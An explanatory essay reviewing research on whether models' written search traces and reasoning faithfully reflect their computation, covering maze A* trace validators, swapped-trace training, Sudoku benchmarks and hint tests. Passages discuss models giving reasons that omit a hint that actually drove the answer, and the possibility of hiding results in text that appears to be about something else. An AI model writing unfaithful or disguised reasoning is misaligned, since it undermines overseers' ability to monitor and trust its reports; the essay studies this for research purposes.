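Some language models can also revise an answer before they write anything. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies a model with 3.5 billion parameters that passes its hidden state through the same four layers repeatedly. The model was trained with varying numbers of passes, so researchers can stop it after any pass and read the answer it would give. When asked how starfish are classified, it first favours "fish" and later switches to the correct answer, "echinoderm".

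Cui and Ye counted a switch as backtracking if one answer led for at least three passes in a row, and a different one later led for at least three and was the final answer. This happened in 32% of cases on their 260 multiple-choice questions. The cases with a switch had 34% higher accuracy than the others. The switch led to the right answer 52% of the time, so the 34% is probably a relative difference, with accuracy of about 39% in the remaining cases. (A gap of 34 percentage points would put them at 18%, worse than random guessing among four options.)

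The comparison doesn't prove that switching causes the improvement, because questions that prompt a switch may differ from those that don't. Comparing each answer just before and just after the switch would be a more direct test. Cui and Ye report that 72% of the abandoned answers were the wrong option closest in meaning to the question, 22% the second closest and 6% the least close. These wrong answers add up to 100%, so if the table covers every switch, the model never abandoned a correct answer and switching could only help. If the table leaves out switches away from correct answers, the benefit is smaller.

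Reading off the current answer shows when it changed but not why. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) says that hidden reasoning removes a model's "most accessible audit trail". Dilgren and Wiegreffe examined how much of that trail one can reconstruct in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026). They trained small language models with two published methods, Coconut and CODI, which replace written reasoning steps with six hidden ones.

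On two sets of logic problems, the models almost always gave the same answer without any hidden steps, even though earlier work had concluded that these steps carry out a parallel search. On arithmetic word problems, the hidden steps did matter, and their content was often recognisable. In one problem, someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight Sudokus at 5 minutes each. Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated each hidden step into the words and numbers it most resembled and found 30, then 40, then 70, the same results a person would write down while working through the problem.

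To test this on a large scale, they started from the final answer and searched backwards through the ten closest tokens at each step for the numbers needed to produce it. They recovered a complete expected calculation for 65% to 93% of the correct answers, depending on the model and training method. This is less surprising because both training methods teach the hidden steps from written solutions. Finding the right numbers also doesn't prove that the model used them. A second test partly addresses this by changing the problem and checking whether the decoded numbers change to match. It found a verified trace for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones, so readers usually can't use a verified trace to find the mistake in a wrong answer.

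Error recovery and a readable record are therefore separate properties. The Tiny Recursive Model can replace every digit in its draft, but the working state that leads to each change doesn't translate into a grid or an argument. A plain masked diffusion model fills in cells in an order that anyone can replay, but it can't change a cell once it's filled. In the transcripts of Giannoulis and colleagues, the same tokens record the search and let the model undo a guess, which makes the two properties easy to confuse.

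## Does a search trace show how the model reached its answer?

An outsider can check more in a search trace in a formal notation than in most explanations. A program can check it line by line and find the first illegal step, even in a trace of several thousand tokens. It can also compare the order of the model's choices with the order the algorithm prescribes. Neither a bare solution nor a network's activations allow such a check, so the trace is the best answer to the complaint that the model is opaque. But the check covers only the text, and a model could write a flawless search and find its answer some other way.

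### An A\* trace and its checker

In the maze traces of Lehnert and colleagues, a "create" line adds a cell to the open list of candidates, and a "close" line moves it to the closed list of finished cells. The cell's two coordinates come first, followed by the distances travelled and left, each marked with the letter c. In their 3 × 3 example, the search runs from (0, 2) to (1, 0):

| Line | Meaning |
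|---|---|
| create 0 2 c0 c3 | the start: no steps taken, at least three to go |
| close 0 2 c0 c3 | explore the start |
| create 0 1 c1 c2 | its only free neighbour |
| close 0 1 c1 c2 | explore that cell |
| create 0 0 c2 c1 | a new candidate, with distances that add up to 3 |
| create 1 1 c2 c1 | another candidate with the same sum |
| close 0 0 c2 c1 | explore one of the two |
| create 1 0 c3 c0 | the goal, reached from (0, 0) |
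| close 1 0 c3 c0 | the search ends |

The model then writes the path (0, 2), (0, 1), (0, 0), (1, 0).

Valmeekam and colleagues wrote a validator that replays such a trace. It keeps its own open and closed lists, carries out each line in turn, and marks the trace invalid if it finds any of seven errors. The examples here are made up for the maze above.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Parsing error | "create 0 1 c1", which lacks a number |
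| Wall exploration | creating (1, 2), which is a wall |
| Invalid neighbour | creating (1, 0) straight after closing (0, 1), which it doesn't touch |
| Already closed | closing (0, 1) twice |
| Not in open list | closing (1, 0) before any line has created it |
| Goal not reached | stopping before the goal is closed |
| Trace–plan mismatch | following the trace above with a path through (1, 1) |

The path in the last row is legal and just as short, so the answer would still be correct. But the written search reached the goal from (0, 0), so the path can't have come from following that search. Of the seven errors, therefore, only a mismatch bears directly on faithfulness.

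The list also has no error for closing the wrong candidate, although A\* must always close the one with the lowest sum. Valmeekam and colleagues say that they do not check traces for optimality. A trace that passes is a legal search of the maze, but it may not follow A\*'s order. A stricter validator could test the order too, because every line contains the two distances.

### Looking inside a model that writes no trace

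If a model writes only its solution, an outsider can check the solution or try to examine the network itself. Shah and colleagues tried to examine the network of their solution-only Sudoku model. People who solve Sudokus keep track of which digits are still possible in each empty cell, but the model's training sequences contained only the final digits. To test whether it tracked the candidates anyway, the researchers stopped it partway through a puzzle and made it score digits for every empty cell, including cells it would not have filled next. When the solver program had k candidates for a cell, they counted how many of those were among the model's k highest-scoring digits. The average overlap was 93.2% with 35 cells filled and 99.4% with 75 filled.

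These figures flatter the model a little. They cover only puzzles that it went on to solve, and the solver supplies k, so the model never has to decide how many digits remain. Near the end of a puzzle, when most cells have a single candidate, the overlap is little more than ordinary accuracy. The method does recover information that the written solution omits, though, and it needs no search trace. (Shah and colleagues call it probing, but they read the model's output scores and did not train a classifier on its activations, as the term usually implies.)

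Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, trained classifiers on the activations of a 3-million-parameter model that plays Countdown with six numbers. The model writes out its search and uses an explicit token to backtrack. At each point in the trace, a program can work out whether the target is still reachable without backtracking, and the classifiers could detect this from the activations. They also predicted whether the final answer would be right, scoring about 0.94 towards the end of the trace, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Shifting the activations in the direction associated with correct reasoning did not consistently improve the answers, so a classifier can find information that the model may not use, at least not in the form the classifier detects.

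A similar edit worked in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), which studies a model that directs a taxi between intersections. When the researchers replaced the internal signal for the taxi's position with the signal for another intersection, the model chose the right move for the new position in 93% of 200 scenes. With random signals, it did so in 8%. A probe together with a successful edit is stronger evidence about a computation than an untested trace, but researchers have to decide in advance what to look for, whereas a trace lays out a whole sequence of steps.

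### Claims that need a proof

A verifier can check a completed Sudoku or a path through a maze without knowing how the model found it, so a trace adds nothing to our confidence in a correct solution. A claim that a problem has no solution can't be checked this way, because there is no solution to check. Likewise, a path shows that the goal can be reached in that many steps, but not that there is no shorter path.

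Satisfiability solvers handle this through proof logging. Take the earlier formula with the clauses (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c) and (not b or not c). Its only solution has b false and c true, so adding the clause (b or not c) leaves it with none. A solver can prove this with a log of two lines:

| Logged clause | How a checker confirms it |
|---|---|
| (a) | If a is false, (a or b) forces b = true, which breaks (a or not b) |
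| the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy | (a) forces a = true, then c = true, then b = true, which breaks (not b or not c) |

For each line, the checker sets the new clause to false and applies rule propagation until an existing clause is violated. It then adds the new clause to the formula for use in later lines. The check involves no guessing and doesn't depend on the solver being correct, because a faulty line fails the test.

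The log doesn't need to include the solver's guesses or the reasons for them. It can therefore prove that no solution exists without faithfully recording how the solver found this out. A valid log can also be far too long to read. In 2016, Heule, Kullmann and Marek produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes for a problem about Pythagorean triples.

A complete search trace can serve the same purpose. An A\* trace that explores every reachable cell without meeting the goal proves that no path exists, provided the checker also confirms that no neighbour is missing. (An omitted neighbour is not among the seven errors above.) For a claim like this, a valid trace is enough, whether or not the model used it.

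Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that trust should come from verifying the solution, not from the text that precedes it. That works when the solution is a path or a grid, but if the answer is "impossible", the preceding text may be the only thing to verify.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

Valmeekam and colleagues used their validator to measure how often correct paths follow valid traces. They trained transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 × 30 cells. Some models learned from mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm, and others from grids with randomly placed walls like those of Lehnert and colleagues. Each model then attempted 1,000 mazes of each of five types. A path counted as correct if it was legal and reached the goal, even if it was not the shortest.

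The model trained on Wilson mazes solved 79.9% of them, and 97.7% of its correct paths came after a valid trace. The model trained on mazes with random walls solved 56.2% of that type, and 81.1% of those correct paths came after a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that a trace's validity does not reliably predict whether the path is correct.

Their standard is very strict, since one bad line invalidates a trace of thousands of tokens. Another experiment gives an idea of how rare bad lines are. The researchers trained a model on 50,000 Wilson mazes whose A\* traces had 1,000 to 3,500 tokens, then tested it on easier and harder mazes. The last column below is an estimate based on the midpoint of each range and five tokens per line, assuming independent errors.

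| Length of the A\* trace | Mazes solved | Valid traces among correct paths | Lines per error (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1,000 tokens | 72.8% | 93.2% | 1,400 |
| 1,000–3,500 (as in training) | 67.8% | 87.9% | 3,500 |
| 3,500–4,000 | 35.0% | 61.7% | 1,600 |
| 4,000–4,500 | 16.2% | 51.8% | 1,300 |

Length explains only part of the fall in validity. If the model had kept the second row's error rate, about 78% of the traces in the last row would have been valid. The model makes more errors per line on any length it did not see in training, including shorter ones. Even so, where it finds a correct path, it writes over a thousand legal lines for each illegal one, so the trace can still help someone locate a fault.

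The breakdown of errors is more worrying for faithfulness. Across all five maze types, 8.2% of the Wilson-trained model's outputs contained a legal search that reached the goal, then a different path from the one the search had found. The validator found no error in another 42.6%. So when the written search succeeded, the model gave a different path about one time in six.

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, found a similar gap in computer-generated word problems. The benchmark, iGSM, records which quantities each calculation depends on, so a program can check the source of every number as well as the arithmetic. They trained models on valid solutions with up to 15 operations. On problems of that size, correct answers and valid traces nearly always occurred together, but on the hardest problems 31.6% of correct answers had invalid traces.

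More than half of these invalid traces had no errors of form or arithmetic, but failed because a step used the wrong quantity. In one illustration, two different quantities both equal 21, and a step adds the wrong one. The result is the same, so a reader who checked only the sums would not notice the error.

Puduppully and colleagues also question what a sensible-looking order of steps can tell us. The benchmark's valid solutions calculate only the quantities that the question requires, and earlier researchers took models' ability to do the same as evidence of planning. But models trained on valid solutions with unnecessary steps wrote unnecessary steps too. When the team asked about a different quantity in the same problem, some calculations from the original question remained. A model's steps may therefore resemble an efficient algorithm because of the training data, even if the model did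 not work out which steps it needed.

### Traces from the wrong maze

In their best-known experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues kept each training maze and its correct path but swapped the traces between mazes, so every trace described a search of some other maze. They also trained a model on solutions only. The table gives the percentage of mazes solved.

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
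|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, solution only | 10.0 | 6.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, correct traces | 79.9 | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Wilson, swapped traces | 83.3 | 85.0 | 52.6 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls, correct traces | 40.8 | 44.6 | 19.9 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls, swapped traces | 45.8 | 51.0 | 29.0 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

The first three types of maze have no loops, and the drunkard's walk produces caves with open chambers. The models trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, but they solved about as many mazes as the others, and in some columns far more. Their advantage on random walls remained when the researchers retrained both models from a different random start, with the swapped-trace model solving 86.8% of mazes and the other 64.9%.

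Kambhampati and colleagues call this experiment a "causal intervention", and in one sense it is, because it shows that training on a trace can be useful even if the trace describes the wrong maze. But the intervention changes the training data and so produces a different model. The model trained on swapped traces had to learn to find paths without help from their content. A model trained on correct traces can instead copy the path from the search it has just written, which is easier. The first model's success therefore doesn't show that the second ignores its trace.

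The cave results are some evidence that models trained on correct traces rely on the traces they generate. These models solve far fewer caves than the swapped-trace models do. After training on Wilson mazes they solve none, against 11.7%, and after training on random walls they solve 62.1%, against 95.4%. If they ignored their traces, a bad trace would do no harm, and they should solve roughly as many caves as the swapped-trace models. However, the gap could have another explanation, because some traces run to the length limit and leave no room for a path. Parsing errors are also at least three times as common in the models trained on correct traces.

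The researchers also swapped only some of the traces, using a smaller set of 50,000 Wilson mazes. Accuracy dipped with mixed traces and recovered when nearly all were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their meaning. But the model with half its traces swapped wrote a valid trace before 81.2% of its correct paths. If it had reproduced the mixture, and its answers had nothing to do with the traces, the figure would be about 50%. The higher figure might mean that valid traces lead to correct answers. It might also reflect how the model chooses tokens, because each maze has only one correct starting cell, while the swapped traces start all over the grid.

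A larger model gives a different picture. Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a pretrained language model, on 50,000 Wilson mazes, with the A\* traces written out in English sentences:

| Training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Drunkard's walk | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution only | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct traces | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
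| Swapped traces | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

They take this as preliminary support for their earlier findings, mainly because the model trained on swapped traces outperforms the original, which solved 1.3% of Wilson mazes. But the model trained only on solutions improves at least as much on four of the five maze types, so the swapped traces seem to add nothing. Correct traces do help, most clearly on depth-first mazes, which have long corridors. On those mazes, every correct path followed a valid trace. Qwen3-8B may have seen maze problems before, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, it is evidence against the idea that a trace's content makes no difference.

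### How can meaningless text help?

Swapped traces may help because they let the network do more computation before it answers. Every token a model writes adds another set of activations, which later tokens can use even if the token itself means nothing. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained transformers to write a row of dots before answering, and the models solved two algorithmic tasks that they could not solve when answering immediately. However, learning to use the dots was difficult and required specially designed training data. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (Zhu, Wang and Sui, 2025) suggests that the models store intermediate results in the hidden states above such filler tokens.

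Filler tokens such as dots can't completely replace written steps, because a dot contains no result for the next pass to start from. A row of dots lets the network do more calculations in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many calculations can build on one another in sequence.

The iGSM results are consistent with this. Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces swapped between unrelated problems, and these models still answered 82% of problems of the familiar sizes correctly. The average hides a steep decline:

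| Operations needed | Correct after training on swapped traces |
|---|---|
| up to 4 | nearly all |
| 5 to 7 | 82–96% |
| 11 | 30% |
| 15 | 20% |
| 20 to 23 | 16–17% |

Always answering zero would score about 15%, so the swapped-trace models were almost useless on long problems. The model trained on valid traces scored 98.8% at 15 operations and 58.0% at 23, so irrelevant text did not replace a written chain of results in this experiment.

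Puduppully and colleagues also shuffled part of each training trace. With a 10% shuffle, no trace passed the checker, yet accuracy was as good as with intact traces, even on the hardest problems (60.1% against 58.0%). With a 30% shuffle, accuracy on those problems fell to 27.8%. A lightly shuffled trace probably still contains most of the numbers the model needs, but it fails the checker just as a trace from an unrelated problem does. A validity of 0% is therefore a poor measure of how much useful information a trace contains.

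Kambhampati and colleagues seem to overlook this difference when they discuss Dualformer, an extension of Lehnert and colleagues' maze model. Dualformer was trained on A\* traces with some steps removed, and they cite its success as an example of wrong traces improving a model. A trace with missing steps is invalid, but it still comes from a search of the right maze and may help the model find the path.

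It remains unclear how much of the benefit in the maze experiments comes from the length of the traces alone. Valmeekam and colleagues compared swapped traces with no traces. They did not include a model trained to write the same number of dots, which would have separated the effect of length from any effect of maze-like text. In what they describe as speculation, Kambhampati and colleagues suggest treating the trace as an addition to the prompt that makes a correct answer more likely, whether or not a person can interpret it.

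### Reinforcement learning and the length of the search

Training on answers alone can also separate a trace from its meaning. Valmeekam and colleagues continued training their models with GRPO, the reinforcement learning method that Qin and colleagues used on Countdown. The reward depended only on the path. These are the results on random-wall mazes for the model that had learned from correct traces of such mazes, with the last two columns calculated from the others:

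| Checkpoint | Correct paths | Valid traces among correct paths | Correct path, valid trace | Correct path, invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.2% | 81.1% | 46% | 11% |
| 70 | 82.4% | 65.3% | 54% | 29% |
| 140 | 89.1% | 43.4% | 39% | 50% |

In the first half of training, the model solved more mazes with valid traces and more with invalid ones. In the second half, its accuracy rose another seven points, but valid traces became much rarer. For the model trained on Wilson mazes, accuracy on Wilson mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of valid traces stayed at 97% to 98%. Reinforcement learning therefore doesn't always make traces less valid, but nothing in the reward prevents a decline.

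The increase in invalid traces comes mostly from one type of error, closing a cell that was not in the open list. Across all maze types, the share of outputs in which this was the first error rose from 18% to 40%. A model could make this error by skipping the line that creates a cell and going straight to the line that closes it, in which case the trace would be shorthand for a sensible search. The error could equally be a sign that the search has stopped making sense, and we can't tell which from the error counts.

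Valmeekam and colleagues also compared the length of the models' traces with the difficulty of each maze, measured by the length of its A\* trace. For the Wilson-trained model, the ordinary correlation over all types of maze was 0.008, and they conclude that length is largely unrelated to difficulty. But the results differed greatly between types of maze. On Wilson mazes, ranking the model's traces by length gave almost the same order as ranking them by difficulty (a rank correlation of 0.98). On random-wall mazes, none of which the model solved, the rank correlation was 0.02.

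On familiar mazes, the length of a trace is a good guide to how much searching A\* would do, but a long trace on an unfamiliar maze may only mean that the model is failing to find a path. In a test on 100 grids with nothing between the start and the goal, the model solved five and in many cases kept writing until it reached the 32,000-token limit.

### Changing a trace halfway through

A more direct test of whether a model uses its trace is to change a step midway and see whether the answer changes to match. Unlike swapping traces before training, this does not alter the model.

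Zhu and colleagues did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter language model that they had fine-tuned to multiply numbers digit by digit and to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of numbers. They replaced one number in the model's written working, deleted everything after it, and let the model finish. A program calculated the result the model should reach if it used the changed number.

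In one example, the model was multiplying 8493 by 7 and had carried a 2. When the researchers changed the 2 to a 4, the model wrote 59471 instead of 59451, as the altered carry implies. The edits often worked as predicted on both tasks, but less often on multiplication. When they failed, the most common reason was that the model had taken a shortcut. For example, when it multiplied 7967 by 1000, changing a carry altered the next digit in the working but not the result, presumably because the model had copied 7967 without using the working. The same model can therefore use its written steps in one part of a calculation but not in another.

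In the same experiment, Zhu and colleagues removed the words from the multiplication traces, leaving only numbers and symbols. The traces became much harder for a person to follow, but models trained on them were about as accurate as models trained on the original traces.

*The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) also finds that the role of the trace depends on the task. It measures how much each part of a model's activations contributes to the answer. When models trained with written steps compared or sorted numbers, there was no clear link between particular tokens and the answer. When they had to look up one fact and use it to look up another, the link was strong and followed the order of the steps. Models without written steps could do the first two tasks but failed at the third, so the trace seems to matter most for tasks that models can't do without it.

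In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers took complete arithmetic traces from an earlier and a later stage of a model's training and gave them to the model at each stage. The later traces ended in the right answer on 97 problems, and the earlier traces on 90. Replacing the earlier traces with the later ones raised accuracy by 7 percentage points for the earlier model and 4 for the later one, so both models evidently used the text they received. But a complete trace ends with the answer, and copying the last line could produce the same effect, so changing the middle of a trace is more informative.

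These calculations have no dead ends. In a search, a model might backtrack and undo a planted error, which makes the result of an edit harder to interpret. The history entanglement that Phua and colleagues found does show that the text of a search influences the model's next move, though in a way that the algorithm doesn't allow.

Mazes with loops avoid the problem of planted errors, because one can change the search without introducing a mistake for the model to correct. In the 3 × 3 maze, the candidates (0, 0) and (1, 1) are tied, so A\* may explore either, and both lead to valid paths. Suppose one rewrites the trace so that it closes (1, 1) and reaches the goal from there. A model that takes its path from the trace should now go through (1, 1), while a model that finds its path in some other way should keep its original path. For comparison, the same change should have no effect on a model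 trained on swapped traces.

The Sudoku transcripts of Giannoulis and colleagues need a different test, because the model can't write one solution in its trace and give another at the end. It could still have computed the correct digits in advance and merely be imitating a search. One could test this by replacing a correct guess with a wrong digit and looking at the cells the model fills next. The rules determine which digits follow from the wrong guess, and some of them will differ from the solution. If the model writes those digits and then reports a dead end, it is working from the trace. If it continues with the digits of the true solution, it didn't use the guess to find them.

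## Does the argument hold for the written reasoning of large language models?

Large language models now write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and the text often looks like a search, in which the model tries something, writes "wait", and tries something else. But this reasoning has a different origin from the traces in the earlier experiments, where the models mostly learned a fixed notation from a program.

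Kambhampati and colleagues describe how such a model learns, with DeepSeek-R1 as their example. As with the maze models, reinforcement learning rewards only a correct final answer, not the steps before it. An earlier version, R1-Zero, mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so DeepSeek used extra data and filtering to make R1's text more readable.

The text is also ordinary prose, so no algorithm defines a valid next step. The maze validator could reject a line because A\* has rules about which cells a search may close. No program can check "let's try a different approach" in this way, although it can still check single claims, such as a sum or a digit in a Sudoku cell. The dead ends aren't labeled either. If a model learns to backtrack during this training, that is because backtracking led to more correct answers, and how well this works has to be tested by experiment.

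### Language models on Sudoku

Giannoulis and colleagues found that none of five language models could complete a Sudoku, and reported that the reasoning models among them couldn't go back and revise a wrong inference. The prompt weakens this evidence, because the researchers used it to ask for human-style logic and to tell the models not to use or simulate algorithms such as backtracking, which discouraged the behaviour they found missing. Without such guidance, the models tended to turn to code or a backtracking algorithm. The reasoning models also attempted only ten puzzles in each format, because each puzzle took them several minutes. A model that could solve a quarter of such puzzles would still fail all ten about 6% of the time.

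Other tests up to spring 2026 gave similarly low scores. Seely (2025) introduced Sudoku-Bench, which consists largely of Sudokus with extra rules, and found that the best models solved fewer than 15% of the puzzles unaided. Karasawa and Ichikawa (2026), in *HRMモデルの Sudoku-Benchへの適用*, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 handmade Sudokus with standard rules from the same benchmark. The models solved between 0% and 4%. When they placed one digit per turn, Claude Sonnet 4.5 placed an average of 4.87 correct digits before it made a mistake or stopped. The cap of 8,192 output tokens was tight, but removing it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score only from 0% to 2%. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), only Kimi K2 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro had any success with Sudoku, and only at the easiest level.

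A transcript in *BeyondBench* (2025) illustrates one way to fail. On a Sudoku with 45 blank cells, a small Qwen3 model without extended reasoning filled 12 cells correctly, and the reasoning version filled 28. The reasoning version then tried to backtrack and lost track of which cells its retreat affected. This is the same bookkeeping that the Sudoku transcripts of Giannoulis and colleagues demand, but their model had practised it on millions of puzzles. (One transcript from a model with 4 billion parameters can't show how common the problem is.)

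By October 2026 the scores had changed completely. In April, *Lattice Deduction Transformers* tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on 200 puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, and none of the models solved any. In October, three newer models attempted three kinds of puzzle, 50 of each. The models received only a prompt containing the puzzle, and the researchers don't mention any tools.

| Model | Sudoku-Extreme | Snowflake Sudoku | Maze-Hard | Average tokens per Sudoku-Extreme puzzle |
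|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 100% | 26% | 28,336 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% | 100% | 26% | 50,794 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 44% | 96% | 12% | 18,797 |

With 50 puzzles, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the order of the models is uncertain. The paper gives the reasoning effort and token limit for October but not for April, so different settings may explain part of the improvement. Even so, the claim that language models can't solve hard Sudokus in writing is out of date.

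Many of the remaining failures were unfinished runs. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the limit of 100,000 tokens on 14 puzzles, and provider errors ended 6 and 11 runs of the two OpenAI models, after up to 52 minutes. Excluding those runs, Astra solved about 77% of its puzzles, Opus 75% and Sol 56%. These figures somewhat overstate performance, because the puzzles that take longest are probably the hardest.

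The wrong grids tell us more about error recovery. Most of them broke a row, column or box rule (12 from Sol, 4 from Astra and 3 from Opus). A repeated digit in a row is about the easiest mistake to find in a finished grid, so either the models didn't check for these errors, or they found them and answered anyway.

Snowflake Sudoku uses the digits 1 to 6 on irregular boards. A solver that applies only elementary filling rules can't solve any puzzle in the test, and it has to guess three times on the median puzzle in the full test set. The language models solved nearly all of the test puzzles in a few thousand tokens. They must therefore either recover from wrong guesses or make deductions that the simple solver can't, and the scores don't show which. On the mazes, some of the failures were copying errors. Each model returned 16 to 18 malformed grids, almost always with a row of 29 characters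 instead of 30. Paths longer than the shortest one were about as common.

The same researchers also fine-tuned a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on 1,000 puzzles to write the 81 digits of the solution without showing any working. It solved none of 256 Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, even with 32 attempts at each. When they trained and tested it on much easier grids, with 32 randomly placed blanks, it solved 8.7% in one attempt. They didn't also train it to write out a search, which would have tested the trace directly, so the experiment shows only that a pretrained model doesn't easily learn to solve Sudoku without one.

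Karasawa and Ichikawa point out that a language model with external tools can solve these puzzles, although they didn't test this. If a model writes and runs a backtracking program, the program does the error recovery, so a perfect score would be weak evidence about the model's written reasoning.

### What a rule checker adds

A tool that only checks the rules is more informative, because the model still has to find the solution. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (Waugh, 2026) tested models in two ways on 300 logic puzzles of 20 kinds, including Sudoku. In the first, the model gave its complete solution in a single response. In the second, it could make moves on a board, check whether the position broke a rule, and reset the puzzle. The checker identifies the broken rule and the cells involved. It doesn't suggest a move, and it can't detect when a position that breaks no rule has no solution.

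| Model | Single response | With board and checker | Puzzles compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, highest effort | 20.2% | 56.0% | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, extended thinking | 28.6% | 33.3% | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no extended thinking | 0% | 30.0% | 30 |

GPT-5.2 gained far more from the tools than Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, so the benefit depends heavily on the model. The tools provide more than error messages, so GPT-5.2's gain does not show that it could solve many more puzzles just by noticing its own mistakes. The board also records the current position, which the small model in *BeyondBench* failed to track for itself, and the model can keep working for many turns. The median attempt had 29 turns, and the longest lasted over 14 hours. Waugh did not test the board without the checker, which would have separated these benefits.

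Even with these advantages, no model solved more than a third of the Sudokus. In the single-response test, GPT-5.2 solved 0.33% of all 300 puzzles with reasoning switched off and 27.0% at the highest setting. This supports the general argument that written steps help, but a higher setting gives the model more room both to make straightforward deductions and to reconsider earlier steps, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed.

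### Finding mistakes and fixing them

Earlier research had already distinguished finding an error from correcting it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that the language model PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words and tracking shuffled objects. In one example, the model sorts four words but drops one from the list at step 4. The researchers marked the first mistake in each solution, if there was one, and asked five language models to locate it or say there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.87% correct. People without special training agreed almost perfectly on where the mistakes were.

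When the researchers gave a model the location of the mistake and let it continue from there, its results improved on all five tasks, and most answers that had been right stayed right. The location is a large hint, because it also reveals that there is a mistake. Still, the result fits the requirements for recovery in a search, where a solver can have an alternative available but never use it because it doesn't detect the dead end.

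More checking doesn't necessarily solve the problem. When the models reasoned about each step separately, they reported more mistakes in solutions that had none. Tyen and colleagues suspect that every extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. Phua and colleagues found the same danger in search, where abandoning a good branch did more harm than staying too long on a bad one. Models may also be able to learn error detection as a separate skill, since a small classifier trained on other tasks found mistakes better than a prompted large model did.

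All of these models are obsolete, and they were mostly looking for another model's mistakes rather than their own. In October 2026, much stronger models produced Sudoku grids that broke the rules, which shows that they still fail to notice errors or to act on them, though now in a minority of their answers.

Reasoning models produce text that reads as if they had noticed mistakes. DeepSeek highlighted an "aha moment" in R1's output, in which the model seemed to realise something in the middle of a solution. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the word "aha" is no evidence of sudden insight, because the only difference between the model before and after it is one more token in the input. They are right about the word, but this doesn't show that reflection can't matter. A token can change everything that follows, and the model may have written it because an earlier calculation exposed a conflict.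 In the Sudoku transcripts of Giannoulis and colleagues, the token *d* both marks a dead end and redirects the search.

The main difference is that a program can check whether *d* is true, whereas "wait" has no agreed meaning, so researchers have to measure its effect. They could stop the model just before the reflection, make it answer, and compare that answer with the one it gives after continuing. If the two nearly always agree, the reflection is mostly confirmation. If they differ, the researchers also need to count how often wrong answers became right and right answers became wrong. Huang and colleagues, whose 2023 work Tyen and colleagues build on, found that attempts at self-correction on reasoning tasks often turned right answers into wrong ones.

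### The hint test

Researchers usually test the faithfulness of written reasoning by changing the question. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one option, such as a remark that an expert would choose C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions it. If the hint changes 50 answers and the reasoning mentions it in 20 of those cases, the model scores 40%. In the other 30, the model gives reasons for C that omit the hint. Some answers change by chance between runs, so careful researchers also count how often the model switches to C without a hint.

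Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that the answers of reasoning models are not always faithful to the reasoning written before them. Kambhampati and colleagues find people's surprise at this result more striking than the result itself. In their view, nothing in the training gives the text a reliable connection to the answer, and the swapped-trace experiments with mazes had suggested the same.

A hint test can show that a model left an influence out of its written reasoning, but it can't confirm that the rest of the text is accurate. A model might mention the expert and then add an argument that played no part in its choice. The test also uses an influence that needs no written steps, since a model can read the hint and pick C in a single forward pass. A low score is a good reason to distrust a model's account of why it preferred one option to another, but it is much weaker evidence about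 a calculation that the model could not have done without writing out the steps.

### When the text has to carry the computation

A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, so a chain of calculations too long for those layers must pass through the text. If a task needs such a chain, the text carries at least part of the computation and is informative even if it omits a great deal. This is a reason to expect the trace of a hard Sudoku to reveal more of the computation than a paragraph about a multiple-choice question.

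The argument doesn't establish how large that part is, or that a person could recognise it. A model could in principle store its results in words that appear to be about something else. OpenAI says it has seen no evidence of this in GPT-6 Astra.

The answer then depends on which tasks a model can do without writing out its reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures tasks by the time a person needs for them and looks for the length at which Astra succeeds half the time without a chain of thought. The authors believe this length is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra did so well on several benchmarks that they no longer distinguish easy tasks from hard ones. Leaving those benchmarks out gives 9.2 minutes, which the authors consider too low.

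If the estimate is roughly right, the necessity argument gives little assurance about tasks that take a person a few minutes. It gives more about work that takes many hours, but a long job can be a series of short ones. A model could do each part without written reasoning and keep the results in files or in the actions it takes. The assurance therefore depends on the longest stretch of reasoning the model must do in one go, which can't be inferred from the length of the whole job.

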